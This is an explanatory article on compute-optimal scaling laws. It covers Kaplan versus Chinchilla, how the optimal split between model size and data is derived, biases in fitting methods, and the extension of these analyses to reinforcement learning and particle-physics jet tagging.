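# Compute-Optimal Model Size and Training Time Outside Language Modelling

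## Background: scaling laws and the division of a training budget

Compute-optimal training means dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a machine-learning model and the length of its training so that the finished model performs as well as possible. A larger model needs more computation for each training example, so it can process fewer examples with the same total computation. Researchers worked out this trade-off for language models between 2020 and 2022, and have since applied the same analysis to game-playing agents, images, driving, particle physics, interatomic forces, proteins and weather.

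*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two language models that were each trained with a budget of $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. One had 2.80 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on roughly 60 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The other had 4.74 billion parameters, so the same budget covered only about 35 billion tokens. The smaller model finished with the lower error. But a model with only a few million parameters, which could have trained on tens of trillions of tokens within that budget, would almost certainly have done worse than both.

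### The terms

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count, N, is the usual measure of model size. Models train on examples, such as images, stretches of text or moves in a game. Language models take their text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about 1.4 tokens per word in the web pages they used. The training data seen, D, is the number of examples or tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. An epoch is one full pass over a fixed dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues had so much text that none of the runs in their analysis completed an epoch.

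A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. The compute budget, C, is the total number of FLOPs available for one training run. It measures work, so a slow computer can use the same budget as a fast one by running for longer.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3, and one in two gives 0.7. Test loss is the average over text outside the training set. If the model sees each token only once in training, the training loss estimates the same quantity, and Hoffmann and colleagues used a smoothed version of it. No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss always remains, which is called the irreducible loss.

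At each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples, works out how to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, and makes the adjustments. Batch size is the number of examples (or tokens) in the batch. The learning rate sets how large the adjustments are, and a schedule usually lowers it during the run. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered theirs by a factor of ten along a cosine curve. Results got clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run, so that the learning rate never came down fully. Batch size, learning rate and schedule are hyperparameters, meaning settings that the experimenter chooses rather than ones learned in training. A poor choice of hyperparameters can spoil a comparison between models.

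A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from model size, data or compute. It is usually a power law, $y = kx^p$, in which doubling $x$ always multiplies $y$ by $2^p$. The graph of a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan and colleagues found that the test loss of a language model with ample data falls as $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so each doubling of the model reduces the loss by about 5%. Scaling laws are useful mainly because a laboratory can seldom afford to train its largest model more than once. It can instead fit the formula to many cheap runs and use it to choose the settings for the expensive one.

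### Why a token costs six operations per parameter

Dividing a training budget between model size and training time requires an estimate of the compute used per parameter per token. For the transformer, the standard design for language models, the usual estimate is 6 FLOPs, which comes from counting the operations involving a single matrix. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide from the makers of JAX, Google's numerical library, goes through the count.

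A layer whose parameters form a matrix with p rows and m columns processes a token by multiplying a list of p numbers by the matrix. Each of the pm parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this takes 2pm FLOPs. Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are in such matrices, so a forward pass through a transformer with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token.

The backward pass, which works out the nudges, needs two such multiplications per layer. One gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's own parameters, which is the thing that training wants. The other gives the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, and without their gradient the calculation could not travel any further back. Each multiplication costs as much as the forward one, so the backward pass comes to about 4N. Forward and backward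 together make 6N per token, and a whole run costs

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Kaplan and colleagues omitted attention from the estimate. Attention is the operation by which a token draws on the tokens before it, and its term is small when the model is wide compared with the length of text it processes at once. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation, including attention, for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate, which is close enough for this purpose.

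The 2:1 ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute is a little less universal. According to *backward forward FLOP ratio*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the ratio is 1:1 in a network's first layer, because no earlier layer needs a gradient. It can reach 3:1 when batches are very small, because updating the parameters then adds noticeably to the compute.

### Two answers for language models

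Kaplan and colleagues gave the first widely used rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found which size reached the lowest loss at each compute budget. The best size grew as $C^{0.73}$, where 0.73 is the allocation exponent, $a$. Because compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, the data grew as $C^{0.27}$. Under this rule, a tenfold increase in compute makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the training text about 1.9 times larger.

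They also argued that "big models may be more important than big data" and that training to convergence, when the loss has almost stopped falling, wastes compute. Their fits implied that a run should stop when its loss is about 10% above its converged value. Compared with the common practice of training to within about 2%, this reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

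*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* noted that its own laws could not all hold forever. If data grows only as about $C^{0.26}$, and the loss of a data-limited model falls as $D^{-0.095}$, then loss can fall no faster than about $C^{-0.03}$, but the compute law predicted $C^{-0.05}$. The paper estimated that the two would conflict at about $10^4$ petaflop-days, or roughly $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and considered this many orders of magnitude away. Within two years DeepMind had trained Gopher with about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs.

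Gopher was typical of the period. Developers kept enlarging their models and left the amount of text nearly alone, as the figures that Hoffmann and colleagues collected show:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
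| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The last row gives the corrected result. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models of 44 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best model size at each budget in three ways. These gave allocation exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 when the budget grows tenfold. Two further datasets gave exponents of 0.50 (web text) and 0.53 (computer code). The difference from Kaplan and colleagues' result is far too large to be noise, and later work traced it to details of training and of how parameters were counted.

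If N and D both grow as the square root of C, the ratio D/N stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the older exponents, the best ratio would fall to about a third of its previous value with every tenfold increase in compute.

For Gopher's training budget, their fits gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects.

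Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), higher-precision storage of its parameters and a slightly different mix of text. In a trial with 680-million-parameter models, the new optimiser and storage beat the old ones, so some of Chinchilla's margin over Gopher must come from those changes. Chinchilla also had four times as much training text, which raises the chance that the text included test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the exam questions than to raw text prediction. The trial at $10^{21}$ FLOPs is better evidence for the direction of the effect because both models had the same proportions and training settings, though it covers only one budget.

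The 20-to-1 rule also leaves out the cost of using the model after training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. Some developers deliberately train small models far past this ratio because they are cheap to run.

### How firm the 20-to-1 rule is

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is somewhat doubtful, because Hoffmann and colleagues' fits disagree about how the ratio changes with model size. In the first of their three fits, it rises only from 20 for a model of one billion parameters to 21 for a model of one trillion. In the third, it rises from 27 to 94 over the same range. The third fit has the optimal number of parameters growing as compute to the power 0.46. An exponent of 0.50 would keep the ratio constant, and the small difference has a large effect when the fit is extrapolated.

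Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, examined the parameter counts of 50 models whose dimensions Hoffmann and colleagues had published. They report that an earlier replication had already reconciled the third fit with the other two by correcting the fitting procedure and using unrounded constants. When they computed the parameter counts from the published dimensions with the standard formula, none matched the published figures, and the gaps ranged from 3.6% to 15.2%. A modified formula, with a 5 in place of a 4 in the attention term, reproduced 44 of the 50 published counts.

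That left three candidate sets of counts, and they refitted the law with each. The fitted constants hardly changed, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. With the standard formula, the ratio fell by about 0.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.2 with the published counts.

They then deliberately corrupted the parameter counts to test the result. When they multiplied every count by 0.001 or 0.004, the fit broke down and gave no usable ratio. Multiplying by any of the larger constants they tried, from about 0.016 to 1,000, left the ratio flat across budgets but changed its level. A uniform miscount in this range therefore preserves the exponent but changes the allocation coefficient, the constant in front of the power law that fixes how large the best model is at a given budget. Random noise mostly widened the error bars. Adding a constant to every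 count affected the result more, because it distorts small models much more than large ones. As the added constant went from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million parameters, the exponent that ties loss to model size rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to drift with the budget. Errors that systematically favoured large or small models had a similar effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can keep relying on Chinchilla. For language models that seems right, since the real ambiguity in parameter counts is much smaller than the worst distortions they tested. But adding a constant to the parameter count is a realistic mistake. It is roughly what happens when one researcher counts the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and another leaves it out. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the table, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out.

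### What another domain has to supply

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language, and suggested testing them on images, audio and video. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off in other kinds of data. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 scaling studies and found that language generation was still the most common task, and that scaling behaves differently in vision and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward.

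Repeating the analysis outside language modelling raises several problems that were easy to solve for text. It requires a performance measure that changes smoothly enough with scale for a curve to fit it. Test loss does this for text, but a game score may stay at zero for a long time and then jump. It also requires a way to count compute, and $6ND$ holds only where each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per example. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the number of operations in a forward pass at about twice the parameter count for many types of layer. A convolutional layer requires far more because it applies one small set of parameters across a whole image, so two image models with the same number of parameters can require very different amounts of compute.

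The meaning of "data" also varies between domains. In language modelling, data is easy to count in tokens, because text is nearly unlimited and each token is read once. A game-playing agent generates its own examples as it plays, and the compute this takes depends on the game. Weather models have only one historical record to learn from.

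## Deriving the best model size from a budget

The square-root rule for language models follows from two formulas, one for loss and one for cost. The same algebra works in any domain where both formulas hold. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed this one for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss. The term $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss that a model of limited size would have even after perfect training, and $B/D^\beta$ is the extra loss from stopping after a limited amount of training. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to real runs. Loss falls faster with model size when α is larger, and faster with data when β is larger.

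*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla study's data points from a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining $L_\infty = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

Training compute is $C = kND$, where k is the number of FLOPs per parameter per example. For text, k is about 6, but it is larger when each example contains many tokens. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) studies transformers that classify jets (sprays of particles from collisions in high-energy physics). The average jet has about 43 constituents, and each counts as a token, so k is about 256.

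### The derivation

With the budget fixed, choosing N also settles D, because $D = C/(kN)$. Substituting this into the loss formula leaves N as the only unknown:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{kN}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third term rises, so loss is high for very small and very large models and has a single minimum in between. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

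$$-\alpha A N^{-\alpha-1} + \beta B\left(\frac{k}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta-1} = 0$$

Multiplying by N and putting D back in place of $C/(kN)$ gives the condition for the best split:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by about α%, but the budget then covers 1% less data, which raises the data term by about β%. At the best split, these two changes in loss cancel, so no small change in model size helps. If loss falls more slowly with data than with size, the data term is larger than the size term at that split.

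Solving for N and D gives

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{k}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{k}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

and putting these back into the loss formula gives the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest loss reachable at each budget:

$$L^* - L_\infty \propto C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

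The exponent on C in the first formula is the allocation exponent, $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The exponents for model size and data add up to one because N times D has to grow in proportion to the budget. The data exponent, β, is in the numerator of the formula for model size because when loss falls quickly with data, a little extra data lowers it a lot, and most of a budget increase can go to the model. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, simulated the opposite case, with α three times β, where the best model size grows only as $C^{0.25}$ and the data as $C^{0.75}$.

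Halving the reducible loss along the frontier means halving both terms, which takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times the model size and $2^{1/\beta}$ times the data. The compute budget therefore has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/\alpha + 1/\beta}$, which is about 49 with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

### The same exponent in reinforcement learning

The formula looks different in reinforcement learning, but the exponent is the same. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, fitted

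$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{E^{\alpha_E}}$$

to agents learning to play games. E is the number of steps the agent takes in its environment and stands in for D. I is intrinsic performance, the least compute that any model in the family needs to match the agent's score, and A and B are again constants from the fit. The best model size then grows as C to the power

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha_N/\alpha_E} = \frac{\alpha_E}{\alpha_E+\alpha_N}$$

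which is $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ with $\alpha_N$ in place of α and $\alpha_E$ in place of β. For the easy version of StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, they measured $\alpha_N = 0.318$ and $\alpha_E = 0.604$, so the exponent is about 0.65.

The symbol β is the data exponent in the language-model formula, but in the reinforcement-learning formula it satisfies $1/\beta = 1/\alpha_N + 1/\alpha_E$. The reinforcement-learning β therefore corresponds to $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ in the language-model version, the exponent that governs reducible loss.

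### The exponent and the coefficient

The allocation exponent determines how fast the best model size grows with budget, but the size at a given budget also depends on the allocation coefficient, which is $G/k^a$ in the formula above. Two domains could both have an exponent of 0.5 and still have very different best model sizes at the same budget.

For Gopher's budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted give about 40 billion parameters. Their fit has a lower exponent (0.46 against 0.51) and a value of G about eleven times higher, and these differences largely cancel at this budget, so a coefficient means little without the exponent from the same fit.

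Reinforcement learning has much larger gaps. Hilton and colleagues found similar exponents for the video game Dota 2 and for a toy task that rewards an agent for naming a handwritten digit. Yet a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task to be compute-optimal. They were wary of their exact exponents but did not think experimental flaws could explain such large differences in the coefficient. They also cite an earlier measurement in which models that generate small images needed about 20 times as much training as language models.

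Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that in current language models only the coefficients vary, while α and β are both one third for reasons that do not depend on the details of the data. Model size and data then both grow as $C^{1/2}$, reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$, and the best ratio of data to parameters is $(B/A)^3$. Doubling B, the constant that measures how much loss remains for a given amount of data, would raise that ratio eightfold without changing any exponent. The Chinchilla data fit this reasonably well, with published estimates of β ranging from 0.28 to 0.37. Liu and Gore call their claim a hypothesis, and all their evidence comes from language models.

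The constant k also affects only the coefficient. If α and β are equal and each example takes four times as much compute to process, the best model at a given budget is half as large and is trained on half as much data.

### How flat the optimum is

If α and β are both 0.35, close to the refitted values for language, the allocation exponent is 0.5. With four times the compute, the best model is then twice as large and trains on twice as much data. Reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.175}$, so quadrupling the compute removes about a fifth of it.

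Now suppose that someone trains a model twice as large as the best one, on half the data, at the same total cost. The two terms were equal at the optimum. The size term falls to 0.785 of its old value and the data term rises to 1.275 of its old value, so their sum goes up by about 3%. Recovering that 3% by spending more along the frontier takes $1.03^{1/0.175}$ times the budget, or about 18% more compute. The same calculation for other errors gives:

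| Model size, relative to the best | Increase in reducible loss | Extra compute needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1% | 6% |
| 2 times | 3% | 18% |
| 4 times | 12% | 91% |
| 10 times | 34% | 440% |

Because the exponents are equal here, a model that is too small by the same factor costs the same.

The penalty is tiny for small errors in model size but grows quickly as the errors get larger. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that Gopher was about four times too large for its budget, so by this arithmetic a well-chosen model could have matched its loss with roughly half the compute. By contrast, Czech and colleagues fitted the training runs behind Meta's Llama 3 language models in two ways and got recommended token counts that differed by about 60%. At a budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, they estimated that following the worse recommendation would waste 6.5% of the compute,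 or about $1.4 million.

The effect of an error in the exponent grows with the distance of the extrapolation. If the true exponent is 0.5 and a laboratory uses 0.55, then after a thousandfold increase in compute its model is 1.4 times too large and needs about 4% more compute to match a model of the best size. If it uses Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, its model is 4.9 times too large and needs about 130% more compute.

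Because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum, small mistakes in model size raise the loss only slightly. The flatness also makes the exponent hard to measure, since researchers must locate the minimum at several budgets. At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues imply that the best model has about 2.8 billion parameters. They also imply that a 4.74-billion-parameter model, the larger of the two that Hoffmann and colleagues compared directly, would have a loss only about 0.009 higher, on a total of about 2.3. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart only to within about 0.01.

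Small errors in locating the minimum can add up to a large error in the exponent. The budgets in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments spanned a factor of 500. Suppose the estimated best size was 1.5 times too small at the lowest budget and 1.5 times too large at the highest. Each error would change the reducible loss by only 1%, but together they would turn a true exponent of 0.50 into about 0.63. Even with 240 data points, the replication's estimate of 0.513 has a standard error of 0.018.

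The choice of training runs also affects the fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines experiments in which every model trains at about the same ratio of data to parameters. Size and data then rise together, so the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss, and one direction in the space of constants stays almost unconstrained (the paper calls it "sloppy"). Varying the ratio at fixed compute provides the missing information.

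### When cost is not proportional to size

The derivation can also handle models whose cost per example grows faster or slower than their parameter count. Suppose that $C = kN^pD$, so that doubling the parameters multiplies the cost of each example by $2^p$. The same steps give the condition $\alpha A/N^\alpha = p\,\beta B/D^\beta$, and then

$$N^* \propto C^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+p\beta}}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+p\beta}}, \qquad L^* - L_\infty \propto C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+p\beta}}$$

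Setting $p = 1$ gives the earlier result. If α and β are equal, the allocation exponent is $1/(1+p)$, which is one half at $p = 1$. It falls to one third at $p = 2$, because compute then grows faster with parameter count, and rises to two thirds at $p = 0.5$.

The exponent also depends on the unit of model size. Let F be the number of FLOPs needed to process one example, so that $F = kN^p$. The exponent for the best F is then p times the exponent for the best N. With $p = 2$ and equal α and β, the best model's parameter count grows as $C^{1/3}$ and its FLOPs per example grow as $C^{2/3}$. Exponents from two studies are therefore directly comparable only if both measured size in the same way.

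### Four assumptions

All of these results rest on four assumptions, and each one runs into trouble somewhere outside language modelling.

1. Performance follows a smooth law in model size and data. Game scores often do not: in StarPilot, reaching a score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more. Even a smooth loss may follow the law only over part of its range. In the jet study, a model with about 10,000 parameters kept improving steeply until it had seen a few hundred million jets, and below that point there was hardly any trade-off to optimise.

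2. Training cost is model size times data, up to a constant. A power of N is easy to include, as above, but some costs do not depend on the model at all, such as a fixed cost for each step of a simulated environment. The constant can also drift. When Hilton and colleagues made their networks deeper, the number of FLOPs per parameter differed from its average by up to 40%, and they used the average anyway.

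3. Each training step brings fresh data, as in the Chinchilla runs. A repeated example usually teaches less than a new one, and then $B/D^\beta$ is too optimistic. Liu and Gore dispute how much this matters. They argue that the number of optimisation steps is what lowers the loss, so that reusing a large and varied dataset may serve nearly as well as adding to it.

4. Every run is well tuned. L(N,D) is supposed to be the best loss that a model of that size can reach with that much data, which means finding a good learning rate and batch size for every combination. These settings move with the budget: in *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the best batch size grew roughly as the square root of the training data when the model learned several tasks at once. A laboratory that tunes once at a small scale and keeps the settings will find that its large runs look worse than they should, and the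 fit will blame model size or data for it. Hilton and colleagues took their smaller budgets from partway through longer runs, without a separate learning-rate schedule for each, and for that reason warned that their exponents were uncertain.

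## Measuring the optimum and what biases it

The formulas for the best model size contain constants that researchers can only estimate from training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated them in three ways, and most later studies use at least one of these. All three can give a wrong exponent even when the fit looks excellent, which is how language modelling ended up with two incompatible answers.

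### Three ways to find the best size

The envelope method uses whole training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models ranging from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each size four times, with learning-rate schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed each run's loss and plotted it against the compute used so far. The lowest loss at each amount of compute forms the compute-optimal frontier, or envelope. They recorded the size of the model with the lowest loss at 1,500 amounts of compute and fitted a power law relating size to compute, which gave an exponent of 0.50.

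This approach requires no formula for the loss, but it treats the loss partway through a run as the loss of a finished run. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than a shorter schedule would have achieved. Training each size for several lengths keeps this error small, since all the winning points fell in the last 15% of their runs. The 1,500 budgets also make the result look more precise than it is, because the winner can only be one of the sizes that were trained.

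The isoFLOP method compares models of different sizes trained with the same compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. At each one, they trained models of many sizes, each for just long enough to use up the budget, and plotted final loss against the logarithm of model size. They fitted a parabola to each of these valley-shaped curves, called isoFLOP profiles, and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a power law to the nine best sizes as a function of budget, which gave an exponent of 0.49. Every run completes its schedule, so the method avoids the problems caused by half-finished runs. But it assumes that the valley is a parabola and that the experimenter has sampled the right part of it.

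A loss valley is close to a parabola only near its minimum. If α and β differ, one side is steeper, and the fitted parabola's minimum is not the true one. Czech and colleagues measured this error on noise-free losses computed from known formulas, fitting budgets up to $10^{21}$ FLOPs and extrapolating to $10^{24}$. With Chinchilla's published constants and a grid from 1/16 to 16 times the best value, the fit gave 5% too few tokens. With α three times β, it gave 23% too few. The parabola is off by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent was exactly right in both cases and the error was entirely in the coefficient.

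Guessing wrongly where the valley lies causes a different error. If the guesses are all too high by the same factor, again only the coefficient is wrong. If they get worse as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too. Sampling a narrow range of sizes makes this error worse, and sampling a wide range makes the asymmetry error worse, so no width avoids both. Czech and colleagues saw signs that the guesses got worse with budget in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models. When they removed the off-centre and nearly flat valleys from the Llama 3 data, the isoFLOP method and a fit of the whole loss surface gave almost the same optimal model.

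The remaining method is that surface fit, which adjusts the five constants of the loss formula to match the final losses of all the runs, including those with a bad split between size and data. A successful fit predicts the loss of any model on any amount of data, which neither of the other methods can do. However, the method assumes that one formula with one set of constants holds over the whole range of runs.

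Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.46 this way, with an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would take about 600,000 training runs, but the study probably had fewer than 500. One of its lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over runs when it should have summed them. The averages were so small that the program met its stopping rule long before it had found the best constants. The repeated fits that should have measured the uncertainty also stopped early, close to their common starting values, so their results were very similar. At Chinchilla's scale, the resulting constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20.

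Even without such a bug, the surface fit is difficult. In one example from Czech and colleagues, large changes in the constants A and B barely altered the error, while tiny changes in α and β altered it enormously. The sensitivities differed by a factor of about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$, which is hard for a standard optimiser to handle. Once α and β are fixed, linear regression gives the other three constants exactly. Czech and colleagues therefore search over only α and β, which reduces the factor to about 11.

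### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88 in 2020, then lowered it to 0.73 after estimating how much compute their runs would have needed with smaller batches. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.5 two years later and attributed the difference to learning-rate schedules. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model, so a model judged after 5 billion tokens still had nearly its full learning rate, and its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that ended there. This would make short training look worse than it is.

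In June 2024 two groups tested the explanation, and both found that the schedule hardly mattered.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed instead to the 2020 study's parameter count, which left out the embedding table. This table has one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per unit of the model's width. If a transformer keeps the same proportions as it grows, the table grows in proportion to the width while everything else grows as the width cubed, so the table's share of the parameters falls from most of a small model to a trivial part of a large one. They estimate that the table and the rest of the model are the same size when the rest has about 10 million parameters, which is well inside the range of sizes in the 2020 study.

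The effect on the exponent follows from the formula $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. In a very small model, nearly all the parameters are in the embedding table, so the total grows only as the cube root of the number that Kaplan and colleagues counted. Measured against their count, the loss then falls with exponent α/3 instead of α. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, this raises the allocation exponent from 0.51 to $0.366/(0.116+0.366)$, or about 0.76. Pearce and Song simulated training curves from the Chinchilla formula over the 2020 range of sizes, left the table out of the parameter count, and fitted a power law. Its exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters on text from books, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left the table out.

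So simple a correction might seem to close the case. But the 0.73 that it reproduces is the adjusted figure, and the raw runs had given 0.88. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, went back to the raw figure. They recreated the 2020 set-up on two collections of web text, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then changed one thing at a time over more than 900 training runs:

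| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, is as big as the embedding table. Leaving it out understated the size of the largest models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%, which made small models appear to need far less compute than they did.

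Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more text than a small model on a small budget should use in its whole run. Small models therefore had to train for longer than was best just to finish the warm-up. From there, the best amount of data grew slowly as compute increased, so extra compute seemed best used for larger models. Porian and colleagues cut the warm-up to one token per parameter.

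Batch size caused a similar bias. With 524,288 tokens in every batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, probably too few. Once the batch size, the learning rate and one optimiser setting were tuned for each model size, the exponent was about one half. These final runs kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, so the 2022 result does not depend on careful decay. Decay still lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets. The experiments with decay took about twice the compute, because every budget needs its own run, whereas one constant-rate run can serve for all the budgets it passes through.

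The two groups agree that counting matters most but disagree on how much remains after correcting it. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on this because they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song and corrected the flaws separately. Tuning also affected Pearce and Song's results, as using one learning rate for all five models raised their exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

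The last row of the table may be biased. Porian and colleagues chose their settings using models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which might favour runs near that ratio. They think the effect is small because the original settings already suited runs with many tokens per parameter, so better tuning would have added little there.

All three flaws do the most harm at small scale, where almost everyone measures scaling laws, and they would fade if the models were large enough. Looking at the plots would not have exposed the problem, because a straight line explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the runs that gave 0.84 and 0.86, as good a fit as for the runs that gave 0.50 and 0.52.

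### The same dispute over jets

Particle physicists have since had a similar disagreement. The ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider has to work out what kind of particle started each jet, which is called flavour tagging. Its production algorithms were trained on around 300 million simulated jets. According to CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws*, the 2026 ATLAS study *Carpe Datum* extended this to 7.7 billion, and performance kept improving about as regularly as it does in language models. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) reports that the study's models had up to 3 billion parameters.

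The allocation exponents in *Carpe Datum* were 0.10 for model size and 0.90 for data. Under that rule, a thousandfold increase in compute should go into a model twice as large and 500 times as many jets. If both exponents were 0.5, model size and the number of jets would each grow about 32-fold.

In October 2026, *How to scale your HEP ML models* studied the question again with the same kind of transformer and a dataset of about 11 billion simulated jets. The researchers wanted to avoid uneven tuning, which was one reason the 2020 language result was overturned. Searching for the best settings at each combination of model size and amount of data would have taken too much compute, so they fitted rules to predict the settings and used the predicted values for every model in the main experiment.

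The best learning rate can normally shift by orders of magnitude as a network grows. To derive the rules, they first adopted Complete(d)P, a scheme that cancels this shift by rescaling the starting values and learning rates of each type of parameter. In a test on seven network widths, the best learning rate did not change. It still depended mildly on depth, so they divided the learning rate by the square root of the relative depth to remove this effect.

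With model size out of the way, they took a single reference model and varied the batch size b, the number of jets D and the learning rate η together. The best learning rate followed

$$\eta^* = \eta_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{b}{b_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\kappa}\left(\frac{D_{\text{ref}}}{D}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where the quantities marked "ref" are fixed reference values. For a model learning all its tasks at once, κ was about 0.43 and λ about 0.10, so larger batches call for a higher learning rate and longer training for a slightly lower one. The best batch size grew as $D^{0.45}$. Putting the two together, the learning rate should rise slowly with the data, as about $D^{0.10}$. They also varied the shape of the network at a fixed number of parameters, and found that the best ratio of width to depth grows roughly as the square root of model size.

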